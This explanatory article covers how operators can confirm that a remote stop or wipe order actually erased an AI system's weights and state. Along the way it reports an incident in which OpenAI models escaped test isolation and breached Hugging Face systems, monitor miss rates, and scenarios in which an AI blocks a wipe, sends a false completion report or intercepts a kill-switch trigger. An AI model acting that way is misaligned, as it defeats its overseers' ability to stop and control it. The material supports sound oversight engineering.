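# Confirming That a Remote Shutdown or Wipe Command Has Erased an AI System

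## What a remote erasure order is and what can go unconfirmed

A remote erasure order is a technical or legal command to stop an AI system on a distant machine and erase it. The AI system here means the model's weights and the running processes, stored memory and credentials that let it act. The weights are the file of learned numbers that defines the model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Companies have sent wipe commands to lost phones and laptops for years. Sending the command is usually easier than confirming that it worked, because the machine best placed to report the result is the one the order erases.

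An example server has eight accelerators, the processors that do a neural network's arithmetic, each with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. It also has 30 TB of solid-state storage, which holds a 500 GB weights file, and a single 10 Gbit/s link to the outside world. The operator, in another country, sends the wipe command. Two seconds later the link goes dead, before the operator has received any reply.

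These figures fit NVIDIA's DGX H100 server, which companies already use. It has eight accelerators with 640 GB of memory between them and eight 3.84 TB data drives, for a total of 30.72 TB. It also has parts that matter a good deal for erasure but that a quick description leaves out: 2 TB of ordinary system memory, two 1.92 TB drives for the operating system, and a small management computer (the baseboard management controller, or BMC) with its own network port. In the example, the server has all of these parts, and every port reaches the outside through the one link.

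The link carries at most 1.25 GB a second, so sending out the whole weights file would take 400 seconds. In the two seconds between the command and the link's failure, at most 2.5 GB could have left, or half a percent of the file. A complete copy therefore did not leave by that route after the command was sent, though one could have left the day before. The command is tiny and probably arrived. Overwriting 30 TB in two seconds would require a write speed of 15 TB a second, far beyond any such server, but destroying an encryption key can take much less time than that. So when the link failed, a wipe by overwriting had at most begun, while a wipe by key destruction may already have finished.

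The question became pressing in 2026. OpenAI later reported that in July its models got past the controls isolating an internal cybersecurity test from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to consider a "kill switch" for advanced AI, nearly two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express (2026). People often use "kill switch" to mean quite different things.

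### Four things an operator may want

The mildest order is to stop the computation. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system that the company announced in November 2026 for its research computers, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the steps. Each research job carries an identifier, and the engine that runs the model checks the identifier with a central service before it produces any output. Once a person or a monitoring program marks the job as stopped, the engine refuses its requests. The procedure does not change the model's weights, and the job's own code keeps running and can keep sending requests.

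An operator may instead want to withdraw access by cutting the system off from its users, its accounts or the network. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The computation may well continue, but it can no longer access much.

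Stopping a system and withdrawing access to it often happen together, and to a remote observer this can look like erasure. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research prototype involved. Encrypted weights are effectively erased only when every copy of the key is gone, because until then they can still be decrypted.

A stronger aim is to erase this machine, meaning to make the weights and stored state on one particular server unrecoverable. Whether data is unrecoverable depends on how much effort someone puts into recovering it. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the American standards agency's guide to wiping storage, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A wipe that stops a curious buyer of second-hand drives may not stop a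 state laboratory, so an operator who asks for confirmation has to specify which adversary the wipe must withstand.

Erasing every copy is much harder, because weights are stored as a file and files are often backed up. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch for one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", perhaps a matter of pulling a plug, whereas a global one might go as far as shutting down the internet. But even in the easy case, cutting the power doesn't erase the stored copy. On the example server, it soon clears the accelerators and system memory but leaves the 500 GB file on the drives, where it can be loaded again once the server is turned back on.

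These aims can conflict, so erasure is not simply a more thorough way of stopping a system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill, would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights, so an operator could be obliged to stop a system without erasing it. Removing particular training data from a model, known as machine unlearning, is a separate task. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys the ways to verify it, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) offers a cryptographic proof of it but does not cover the physical deletion of the old weights.

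### The parts of the chain

Ordering and confirming a remote erasure involves five parts: an issuer, a channel that carries the order, a component that executes it, the storage to be erased, and evidence that the erasure happened.

The issuer is whoever has the authority to send the order. An issuer can name the wrong server, sign in with expired credentials, or decline to act even when all the hardware works. Vermeer points out that shutting off a data centre halts everybody's work in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argues that if the people who can shut it off face no liability for leaving it on, it may never be rational for them to shut it off.

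The channel is the path the command travels. The link can fail, or a relay along the way can hold the command in a queue or drop it while the link looks healthy. A second channel helps only if it is separate from the first. In the example server, the BMC has its own network port, but its traffic leaves the building over the same link as everything else. A failure of that link blocks the command, any retry through the BMC, and any report on what happened. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Remote wipes are usually exposed to it because most designs send the command and receive the reply over the same link.

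The component that executes the order may be a program on the server's operating system, the BMC, or the firmware inside a drive. A program on the operating system shares the machine with the AI system it is supposed to remove, so an AI system with administrator rights could disable it. The program may also crash halfway if it is wiping the drive it runs from. The BMC is somewhat independent of the rest of the server. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it is the only part still available when fewer than three of the server's six power supplies work. This makes it a good candidate for a component that can keep working after the wipe, provided nobody has tampered with it.

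A wipe can erase some of a system's storage and miss the rest. The 500 GB file fits once in the accelerators' memory, four times in the system memory and about sixty times on the data drives. A wipe that clears the data drives can miss a copy still running in memory. NVIDIA lists the data drives as self-encrypting, so destroying the key inside each one makes its contents unreadable, but it does not list the two system drives that way. A wipe that relied on those keys alone could leave credentials, logs or another copy of the weights on the system drives. The data drives also form a striped array, which spreads each large file across all eight. If only one of the eight carries out the command, roughly 437 GB of the weights stay readable. The file no longer loads as it stands, but most of its contents have not been erased.

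Evidence comes last. It is whatever lets the operator, or another party checking the operator's claim (the verifier), conclude that the wipe happened, such as a log entry, a message from the server, or a technician's report. A log kept on the wiped drive is erased with everything else. A drive's own report that it has finished erasing comes from the manufacturer's firmware, which may have a bug. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, in the revision that replaced the 2014 edition, addresses how an organisation comes to trust a vendor's implementation of erasure.

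### Why the answer may never come

Most operators expect the evidence to be an acknowledgement, a message from the remote system about the command. An acknowledgement can report either that the command was received or that it was completed, and people often confuse the two. A receipt could easily have arrived within the two seconds, but it would have shown only that the bytes had reached the server. A completion notice for a 30 TB overwrite would have been false if it had arrived that soon.

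An acknowledgement may never return for three reasons. First, the link may be gone, so no message the server sends will arrive. Second, the wipe may have destroyed the component that would have answered, in which case a perfect wipe produces the same silence as a total failure. A designer can make the server send "completed" just before the last step, but that step can still fail after the message is sent. Third, the system may have survived and not be answering because its software has hung, someone at the site has unplugged the cable, or the AI system itself has blocked the order.

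From the operator's chair all of the following look the same.

| Outcome | What happened at the far end | What is left on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The order ran to the end, and the reply was lost or nothing remained to send one | Nothing usable |
| Command never arrived | The link or a relay dropped it | Everything, probably still running |
| Arrived but failed | The executing component crashed, or rejected the credentials, and its error message was lost | Everything, probably still running |
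| Partly erased | The wipe cleared some memory or drives and missed others | Anything from fragments to a complete copy |
| Survived and silent | The AI system, or a person at the site, blocked the order and sends nothing | Everything, possibly on the move |

Knowing the hardware slightly changes how likely each of these rows is, but rules none of them out. Because the link stayed live for two seconds, it is less likely that the command never arrived. If the wipe works by overwriting, it was certainly incomplete when the link failed, though it may have finished unobserved afterwards. It helps little if the link comes back the next day and the server still doesn't respond. The broken link can't explain that day's silence, but a finished wipe would look exactly like a surviving system that stays silent.

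### The cryptographic vocabulary

Suppose instead that a message arrives the next day saying "wipe complete". Anyone who can send messages to the operator's inbox could have written it. Most attempts to get more reliable confirmation use a few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes, that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An operator can use the hash of the 500 GB weights file to recognise a copy on a seized drive. The hash can't be used to show that the file is absent, because a server can keep the 32 bytes whether or not it deletes the file.

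An encryption key is a short secret number used to turn readable data into apparent noise and back. If the weights exist only in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key destroys the weights too. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure. It works only if no copy of the key survives and the accelerators held no decrypted copy of the weights in memory when the key was destroyed.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The message can still be false, because a server whose software wrongly records the wipe as successful will produce a valid signature on that report. Anyone who has stolen the key can also sign a false report.

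A nonce is a fresh random value that the verifier sends with a request and that the signed answer must contain. Without one, somebody who had recorded a genuine "wipe complete" during last month's test could play it back. If the operator put a nonce in the wipe command, a signed reply containing it must have been signed after the operator sent the command, even if the reply arrives a day late. The nonce does not show what was on the drives when the server signed the reply, so the operator still has to establish that.

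## How stop and wipe commands are carried out

Remote wiping is best documented for lost phones and laptops, because Apple and Microsoft publish what each command does and what each reply means. Employers send the commands through mobile device management (MDM), server software that configures, locks and erases a company's devices. A command to wipe an accelerator server requires different tools but goes through much the same stages.

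### A remote wipe, step by step

Apple's protocol for iPhones and Macs runs as follows.

1. An administrator requests the wipe. The MDM server gives the command an identifier and puts it in a queue. Nothing has left the server yet.
2. The server asks Apple's push-notification service to wake the device. The notification doesn't carry the command and only prompts the device to check in.
3. The device connects to the MDM server and reports that it is idle. The server hands over the erase command.
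4. The device replies with the identifier and a status, usually "Acknowledged" or "Error".
5. The device erases itself and restarts in its factory state.

The command's status changes at step 4, before the erasure. Apple could not simply swap the last two steps, because the wipe destroys the certificate that the device uses to identify itself to the MDM server. According to Apple's protocol reference, the device tries to send the acknowledgment only once and erases itself even if that attempt fails. The command can therefore remain unacknowledged permanently even though the phone has been fully wiped.

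On recent Macs, the reported status does not reliably show whether the machine has been erased. These Macs first check whether they can use a fast erase method, and the administrator chooses in advance what happens if that method fails. Under the default setting, a Mac that fails the check replies "Error" and then tries to erase itself another way, so a Mac that reported an error may now be blank. Under a stricter setting, a Mac can pass the check, fail during the erasure and make no second attempt, so the administrator may have an acknowledgement from a Mac that still holds its data.

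In its documentation for the Windows component that handles remote wipes, Microsoft warns that the status code for the more thorough "protected" wipe shows that the PC accepted the command, but not whether the reset succeeded. If something interrupts an ordinary wipe, the PC tries to roll back to its earlier state, and Microsoft says that somebody holding the machine can defeat the wipe by switching it off and on. A protected wipe continues cleaning the disk after a restart, but may leave the PC unable to boot.

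"Pending" is the status people misread most easily, because it describes the server's queue and not the state of the device. Microsoft expects a wipe sent from Intune, its MDM service, to arrive within 15 minutes if the device is on and connected. If the device is off or out of range, the command stays in the queue until the device next checks in. Apple's Find My service treats an offline phone the same way. The wipe is therefore pending whether the phone has a flat battery, is in a metal box that blocks its signal, or has been lost in a lake.

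In the running example, the link stayed up for two seconds after the operator sent the command, which is long enough for steps 3 and 4. If the operator's console had switched from "pending" to "acknowledged" just before the link failed, the operator could conclude that the command had arrived. But the server could be blank, half erased or fully intact.

### What erasure does to a drive

Deleting a file normally removes its entry from the file system's index and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until the system writes something else in that space. The traditional remedy is to overwrite the space with zeros or random data. This works well on a magnetic disk, where an address usually corresponds to a fixed spot on the platter.

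Flash memory, which solid-state drives use, can't replace data in place. A drive writes data in small units called pages, but it can only erase whole blocks of many pages. Each block wears out after a limited number of erasures, so the drive's controller spreads writes across all the blocks, a technique called wear-levelling. When a program overwrites a file, the controller writes the new data to fresh pages, updates its internal map and marks the old pages as stale. The old data stays in those pages until the controller erases their block. The program can't reach the stale pages because the map no longer gives them an address.

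In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remained after a wipe by bypassing the drives' controllers and reading the flash chips directly. When they overwrote single files using several standard procedures, between 4% and 75% of the contents survived on the solid-state drives. They found as many as 16 stale copies of some files. Overwriting a whole drive twice usually erased it, but one drive kept about 1% of its data after twenty passes.

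The researchers also tested the erase commands built into the drives. One drive reported success but had erased nothing, and they could still mount its file system. Two others erased properly only if their firmware had recently restarted, but they did report when the erase failed.

Those drives are now more than fifteen years old, so their failure rates are out of date. The physical cause remains, because solid-state drives still contain more flash than their advertised capacity, to give the controller room to work. Wei and colleagues put the surplus at 6% to 25%. Even 6% of the example server's 30.72 TB would be about 1.8 TB, enough to hold three stale copies of the 500 GB weights file where no overwriting program can address them.

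Current drives have a better tool, a sanitize command that acts on all the flash, including the surplus and the stale pages. It can apply a block erase, which resets every block electrically. Once a drive starts sanitizing, it rejects ordinary reads and writes until it finishes, and it resumes after a power cut. The drive's controller still works after the erasure, so the drive, unlike a wiped phone, can report the result in a status log that the server can read. But the report is only as reliable as the firmware, as it was with the drive that falsely reported success to Wei and colleagues.

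The sanitize command can also perform a cryptographic erasure, which on a self-encrypting drive replaces a key of a few dozen bytes. This takes a moment, while overwriting one of the example's 3.84 TB drives at a sustained 4 GB a second would take 16 minutes.

Wear-levelling can also leave an old copy of the key behind. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) describes this fault in a Samsung drive that kept its key material in wear-levelled flash. Apple avoids the problem on iPhones with a small region called Effaceable Storage, which the phone can address and erase directly. A remote wipe destroys the keys there.

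### The NIST categories

NIST published the final Revision 2 of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025. It keeps the three categories of the 2014 edition.

- Clear protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Overwriting with ordinary write commands belongs here.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while the drive may remain usable. Block erase and cryptographic erasure can both qualify.
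- Destroy gives the same protection and leaves the medium unusable, for instance by shredding or melting it.

Of NIST's three sanitisation methods (clear, purge and destroy), a remote operator can normally order only the first two. For the exact commands, NIST now refers readers to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883. For cryptographic erasure, NIST says encryption must have been on before sensitive data reached the drive, and the organisation must account for every copy of the key, including any backup an administrator made.

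Revision 2 also distinguishes verifying a wipe from validating it. Verifying means checking that the chosen technique ran and finished correctly, for example by reading the drive's status log. Validating means deciding from the evidence whether the wipe was good enough to stop the adversary in question from recovering the data. The drive that reported success with its file system intact would have passed a verification that checked only its status.

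The difference matters for remote wipes because an operator can do much of the validation before an emergency. The operator can buy the same drive model with the same firmware, wipe it and have a laboratory read the chips. During the emergency, the operator then only needs to confirm that the wipe command finished on the right drives, which is impossible if the link is dead.

### Everything else on the server

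The drives hold only part of the AI system. A wipe of the example server has to reach at least the following places.

| Place | What it may hold | What clears it | What a wipe easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory, 640 GB | The running weights and the model's working notes on current conversations | A scrub by the driver, or loss of power | Memory that a running process still holds |
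| System memory, 2 TB | A cached copy of the weights file, credentials, work in progress | Loss of power, or deliberate overwriting | Memory that the operating system has freed but not yet zeroed |
| Data drives, 30.72 TB | The weights file and training checkpoints | The sanitize command | Stale flash, if a program only overwrites |
| System drives, 3.84 TB | Logs, credentials, cached downloads, memory swapped out to disk | The sanitize command, sent to these drives too | Both drives, if the command names only the data drives |
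| The agent's memory store | Notes, summaries and a search index | Destroying its key | Backups, and notes derived from deleted ones |

The copy of the weights cached in system memory is easy to forget. Linux, the usual operating system on such servers, uses spare memory to keep files it has recently read. After the server has loaded the weights onto the accelerators, the whole 500 GB file may still be in system memory although no program is using it. Cutting the power usually erases this copy within seconds, though cold memory chips can hold data for longer. Sanitizing the drives doesn't erase it.

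Checkpoints, the snapshots that a training run saves so that it can resume after a crash, are larger than the weights file. If the 500 GB file uses two bytes per parameter, the model has 250 billion parameters. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a full checkpoint often stores a four-byte copy of each parameter and two four-byte running averages for it, or 3 TB in all. Ten such checkpoints would nearly fill the data drives, and each contains the complete model at higher precision than the 500 GB file. A wipe script that deletes the weights file by name would leave all ten checkpoints in place.

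### Scrubbing the accelerators

NVIDIA's H100 accelerators have a confidential-computing mode designed to protect a customer's data even from whoever runs the machine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced how an H100 in this mode clears its memory. NVIDIA documents little of the mechanism, so they instrumented the driver and intercepted its messages. Like the example server, their test machine had eight 80 GB accelerators, but its confidential mode did not support using several together, and they tested one.

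The scrub begins when the driver frees a region of accelerator memory. The driver splits the region into chunks and writes a command to zero each one. It signs every command with a key it shares with a security processor inside the accelerator. The security processor checks the signature, zeroes the chunk and signals that it is ready for the next. After the last chunk, it flushes the caches so that no old data remains in them, then sends a final completion signal. Someone who controls the host machine can see the commands but can't alter them without invalidating the signatures.

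The completion signal, which the security processor sends back to the driver, has no such protection. The security processor can decrypt and verify messages but can't encrypt them, and NVIDIA's design contains no key for messages to the driver. The signal therefore sits in ordinary shared memory, where an attacker on the host can manipulate it, as Gu and colleagues point out. Although the accelerator accepts only genuine erase commands, the driver can't tell whether a report of completion is forged. Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA and recommended stronger protection for the channel.

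The scrub also has to be requested. The driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, beside the customer's software, so an AI system that had taken over that virtual machine might never free the memory. The host can also block the whole procedure, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

### Erasing an agent's memory

An AI agent, meaning a model that works through tasks with tools, often keeps notes from one session to the next. Deleting one note may not erase the information in it, because the model writes new notes from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells her assistant a door code. That evening the agent copies the code into a summary, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Deleting her message leaves the code in the summary and the profile. The paper also reports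 that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

Their scheme, Linera, dates from November 2026 and applies cryptographic erasure to the whole family of notes. Each original message gets a key computed from a master secret S and the message's random tag. Each derived note gets a key computed from the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote the note:

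key(note) = H( key(parent 1), …, key(parent m), F(S, tag of note) )

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without S, and H condenses its inputs into one key. To forget a message, the system "punctures" S by replacing it with a version that can still compute F for every tag except the message's. Nobody holding only the new secret can then compute the message's key, or the key of any note that descends from it. The system does not have to find those notes, and old backups of them also become unreadable.

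In the largest test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the notes for ten long conversations, and an attacker then got every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets. With a separate key for each note, the attacker still recovered 67, because the derived notes kept their own working keys. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

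The drawback is that the system deletes too much. It deletes a note whenever the model had the deleted message in view, even if the note didn't use it. If the model had f messages in view when it wrote a note, and users delete a share p of all messages at random, the note survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. When the model wrote from four messages at a time, deleting 1% of messages should therefore have removed 3.9% of the notes, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8%. When it summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, the loss was 73%.

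This drawback disappears when wiping the entire agent, since the operator can destroy S and lose everything on purpose. The scheme still doesn't cover the model's weights, whatever is in working memory at the moment of forgetting, or copies that left the system earlier, and it assumes that the attacker never saw an earlier version of S. Linera saves the punctured secret by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which can leave the old secret in a stale page on an ordinary solid-state drive. The secret must be stored where the system can erase it, such as the region Apple sets aside on the iPhone.

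Linera's forget operation, as specified, returns no receipt. Ameur and colleagues mention that ForgetAgent issues deletion receipts, but it deletes data only logically and relies on the storage to work as claimed afterwards.

### Stopping a system that runs as a service

Most people use large models as a hosted service, sending requests to a model that runs in a data centre. The simplest way to stop such a system is to end the processes that do its inference, the computation that produces its answers. A management program on a central machine sends the order to each server. With Kubernetes, a widely used program of this kind, a healthy server confirms that the process has ended. If the server is unreachable, Kubernetes lists the process as "Terminating" or "Unknown", much like a pending phone wipe. As Axios notes, a powerful system runs across many machines, so an operator may receive several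 hundred confirmations and still be missing a few.

Revoking credentials gives a more dependable report because the report comes from the operator's own login service, not the remote machine. The service can cancel the agent's keys and confirm that it has done so even while the link to the agent is down. The confirmation covers only future logins. Many services issue access tokens that stay valid for about an hour and accept them without checking with the login service, so an agent may keep working until its token expires. This is one reason for the advice in New Business's guidance on agentic AI to avoid long-lived credentials and revoke elevated access. The agent may also have handed work to other services by the time its token expires, and revoking its login doesn't stop that work.

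A person or a program must first decide to stop the system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company set up after the Hugging Face incident. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

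OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the training run or evaluation.

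Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, since waiting for proof will often mean stopping too late. But the two periods can total an hour, long enough for the example server to send out its whole weights file nine times. That hour also begins only once the monitoring has noticed something. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

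OpenAI wants urgent shutdowns to happen without human involvement. It has told members of Congress about its work on automated shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. In these procedures, the report goes to OpenAI's staff, who can see on their own cluster whether a job has stopped. When a product monitor pauses a single session, OpenAI alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the monitor was wrong. Neither the shutdown procedures nor the session pause removes any model weights.

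Governments have begun to ask other organisations for a similar ability. On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to confine agents in sandboxes, keep them under human oversight and maintain an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug". It also recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. Logs stored away from the agent's machine will show its last recorded action, but the absence of later entries doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, because it may have escaped the logging.

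### Stop mechanisms in separate hardware

The argument for moving a stop control to separate hardware is that an AI system could interfere with a stop program on its own server. NVIDIA (2026) announced such a design in September as part of a platform for AI agents. Its watchdog, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4, a network processor separate from the chips that run the agent. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), this processor sits on the path between the agent and its model in NVIDIA's server design. If the agent tries to break out of its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it.

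NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats within milliseconds. It does so by blocking access or cutting the agent's communications, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*. NVIDIA intends it to keep working even if the agent has taken over the host. An agent cut off from its model can't do much, but its files and the model's weights remain, so Sentry removes access without erasing the system.

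Because Sentry sits on the path, it can observe whether the agent's traffic has stopped without relying on the agent's server. It can't inspect the contents of the drives. In the example, its report would also have to leave the building over the dead link. NVIDIA makes both the monitored chips and the monitor, so a flaw in something they share could disable both at once.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), by Princeton student Joey Forzani, describes a switch inside the accelerator. A small circuit monitors the data that the accelerator writes to memory, at a point invisible to the operating system and the model. The trigger is a 64-byte message, encrypted and authenticated with a secret key stored on the chip. When the circuit detects a valid trigger, it disables or slows the computation. The circuit has no software interface, so software cannot change its settings.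 The message also includes a counter, which lets the circuit reject a recorded trigger that is sent again.

Forzani implemented the design for TinyGPU and VortexGPU, which are far simpler than a commercial accelerator. The implementation is in RTL, a circuit description that engineers use for simulation and later for manufacturing, so the results don't come from a finished chip. In tests, the circuit authenticated triggers, rejected replays and toggled correctly. Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz. Forzani estimates that the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a commercial accelerator's area.

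Delivering the trigger was harder. Forzani tried to hide it in ordinary sentences by encoding the 64 bytes in a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. But a statistical test could pick out the sentences as unusual, and the decoding program looked different from normal inference. An AI system that could recognise the trigger might try to stop it from reaching the circuit.

The thesis's abstract describes an incoming trigger but no outgoing reply, so the operator would have to infer the result from the accelerator's behaviour. If the toggling means that each valid trigger flips the switch instead of setting it to "off", an operator who gets no reply and sends a new trigger to be safe could turn the accelerator back on. A wipe command, by contrast, is safe to repeat because erasing a blank drive does no harm.

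## Why silence cannot confirm erasure

An operator who hears nothing can keep sending a wipe order, because it is safe to repeat. Even a hundred unanswered attempts cannot confirm that the order arrived, though the operator will probably feel more confident by then, perhaps with some reason. In his lecture notes for a systems course at the University of Texas, Mike Dahlin considers a sender who gives up after 100 unanswered tries and concludes that the receiver "may or may not have received message".

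The usual explanation is the Two Generals problem. It is relevant here, but it proves something narrower than people tend to assume, and a wipe adds another difficulty.

### The Two Generals problem

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem as a story about two groups of gangsters in *Some Constraints and Trade-offs in the Design of Network Communications* (1975). The database researcher Jim Gray gave it the name it still has in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978).

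Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. They want a procedure that guarantees either both divisions attack or neither does.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B can't be sure that A will attack, because A will stay put if the acknowledgement is lost. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that reply had arrived.

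No cleverer exchange gets round this. The proof takes the shortest exchange that works and removes its last message.

1. Suppose some procedure does guarantee that both attack or neither does. If no message gets through, neither attacks, since they had no plan.
2. Of all the ways the night could go that end in an attack, pick one with the fewest delivered messages. Call that number n. It is at least 1.
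3. Take the last message delivered that night, and say that A sent it to B. Now imagine the same night, except that the enemy captures this messenger and any who set out later.
4. A has sent and received exactly the same messages as before, so A still attacks.
5. The procedure guarantees that the generals act together, so B attacks too.
6. That makes an attack after only n − 1 delivered messages, although n was the smallest possible number. The procedure therefore can't exist.

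The proof holds even when every messenger gets through. The generals still can't safely attack, because each must allow for the last messenger not getting through.

### Common knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes the generals' problem using a definition of knowledge in which someone knows a fact if it holds in every situation that would look the same to them. By that definition, an operator facing a silent server doesn't know that it is blank, because an intact server can also be silent.

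Knowledge within a group comes in levels. Write E(p) for "everyone knows p", E²(p) for "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on. Common knowledge is all the levels at once:

C(p) = E(p) and E²(p) and E³(p) and …

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. When the order reaches B, B knows about the plan. When the acknowledgement reaches A, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct procedure, generals who attack must have common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* points out that each general would have to learn infinitely many new facts to gain common knowledge, and only finitely many messengers can travel in one night.

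Their general theorem is that, over any link that doesn't guarantee delivery, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge with no messages arriving. One consequence, stated as a theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, is that the two sides can never have common knowledge that a message has arrived. But if both sides can see the same clock, then at five o'clock they have common knowledge that it is five o'clock without exchanging any messages. This is why a lease, a permission to run that ends at a set time, can work over a dead link.

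For an operator, the most relevant part of Halpern and Moses's paper is its definition of a link that doesn't guarantee delivery. Under that definition, anyone who receives nothing must consider it possible that none of their own messages arrived. An operator who accepts that the link is unreliable therefore already accepts, without needing a theorem, that silence may mean the order never arrived.

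### One message would be enough

The result rules out any guarantee that two parties will act together over a link that may lose any message. One party can still learn a fact about the other. If B's acknowledgement reaches A, A knows that B has the plan without any further messages.

An operator who wants to know whether a server is blank isn't planning a joint attack. One fact has to travel in one direction, and the server needn't ever find out whether it arrived. A single truthful completion notice would do. (A false one is a separate danger, which matters most when the AI system itself may resist the order.)

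The result also allows a high chance of success. Generals who accept a small risk could send a hundred messengers and attack. Most operators would accept a similar risk, so the impossibility proof is a weaker obstacle to confirming a wipe than it first appears. The harder problem is finding something on the server that can still send the notice after the wipe.

### Acknowledging before or after the wipe

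A lost reply to an ordinary command is an inconvenience. If one bank's computer sends another a request to record a payment and gets no reply, it can send a query the next day, and the other computer can check its log and respond. Database engineers build on this with a method called two-phase commit. Dahlin can't solve the generals' problem for his students, so he introduces a related one that he can solve, in which two machines must either both make a change or both leave it alone, though not necessarily at the same moment. With two-phase commit, each machine records what it has committed to do in storage that survives a crash, and checks that record after an outage.

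A wipe is harder to confirm than a payment, mainly because a completed wipe leaves neither a log nor a program that could read one.

If the server acknowledges the order before it starts erasing, as Apple's phones do, the message shows only that the server accepted the order. The operator wants an acknowledgement sent after the erasure, but to send one, the server needs a working network connection, a program and usually a signing key, so the wipe has to spare those.

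A sensible compromise is to leave a small reporting program until last. The example server would clear its accelerators, system memory and drives, send its report, and then erase that program. If the report arrives and is true, the operator is unsure only about a few megabytes of software that never held any weights, rather than about the 500 GB file.

The reporter must eventually be erased too. If it erases itself as soon as it has sent the report, the link may lose the report and nothing will be left to resend it. If it waits for the operator's receipt, the link may lose the receipt and the reporter could wait forever. No schedule can guarantee both that the operator gets the report and that the reporter is erased by Friday, because the link may lose everything sent before then.

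The easiest solution is to leave the reporter intact. If it holds nothing secret, it can stay on the machine and answer queries at any time.

### Telling a dead machine from a slow one

Without a reporter, the operator might wait and, after a long enough silence, conclude that the server is gone. Computer scientists call a program that makes this judgement a failure detector. It keeps a list of machines it suspects have crashed.

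Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), study networks with no upper limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a machine may run. No period of silence is long enough to prove that a machine in such a network is dead. Suppose a detector declares a machine dead after T seconds of silence, but the machine is only slow and its next message will arrive one second later. At time T, the detector has received exactly what it would have received from a dead machine, so it wrongly declares the slow one dead. A larger T has the same problem with a slower machine.

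Since mistakes are unavoidable, Chandra and Toueg grade detectors on two properties.

- Completeness concerns missed crashes. In its strong form, every working machine eventually suspects every crashed machine, and goes on suspecting it permanently.
- Accuracy concerns false alarms. In its strong form, no machine comes under suspicion before it crashes.

Completeness and accuracy are each trivial to achieve alone. A detector can be complete by suspecting everything from the start, or accurate by never suspecting anything. An operator who records every silent server as erased is using the first kind of detector.

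Chandra and Toueg consider strong accuracy difficult, if not impossible, to achieve in many practical systems. They show that much weaker accuracy is enough for some tasks. For example, a group of machines can agree on a decision if most of them keep working and, from some point on, at least one working machine is not suspected by any of the others.

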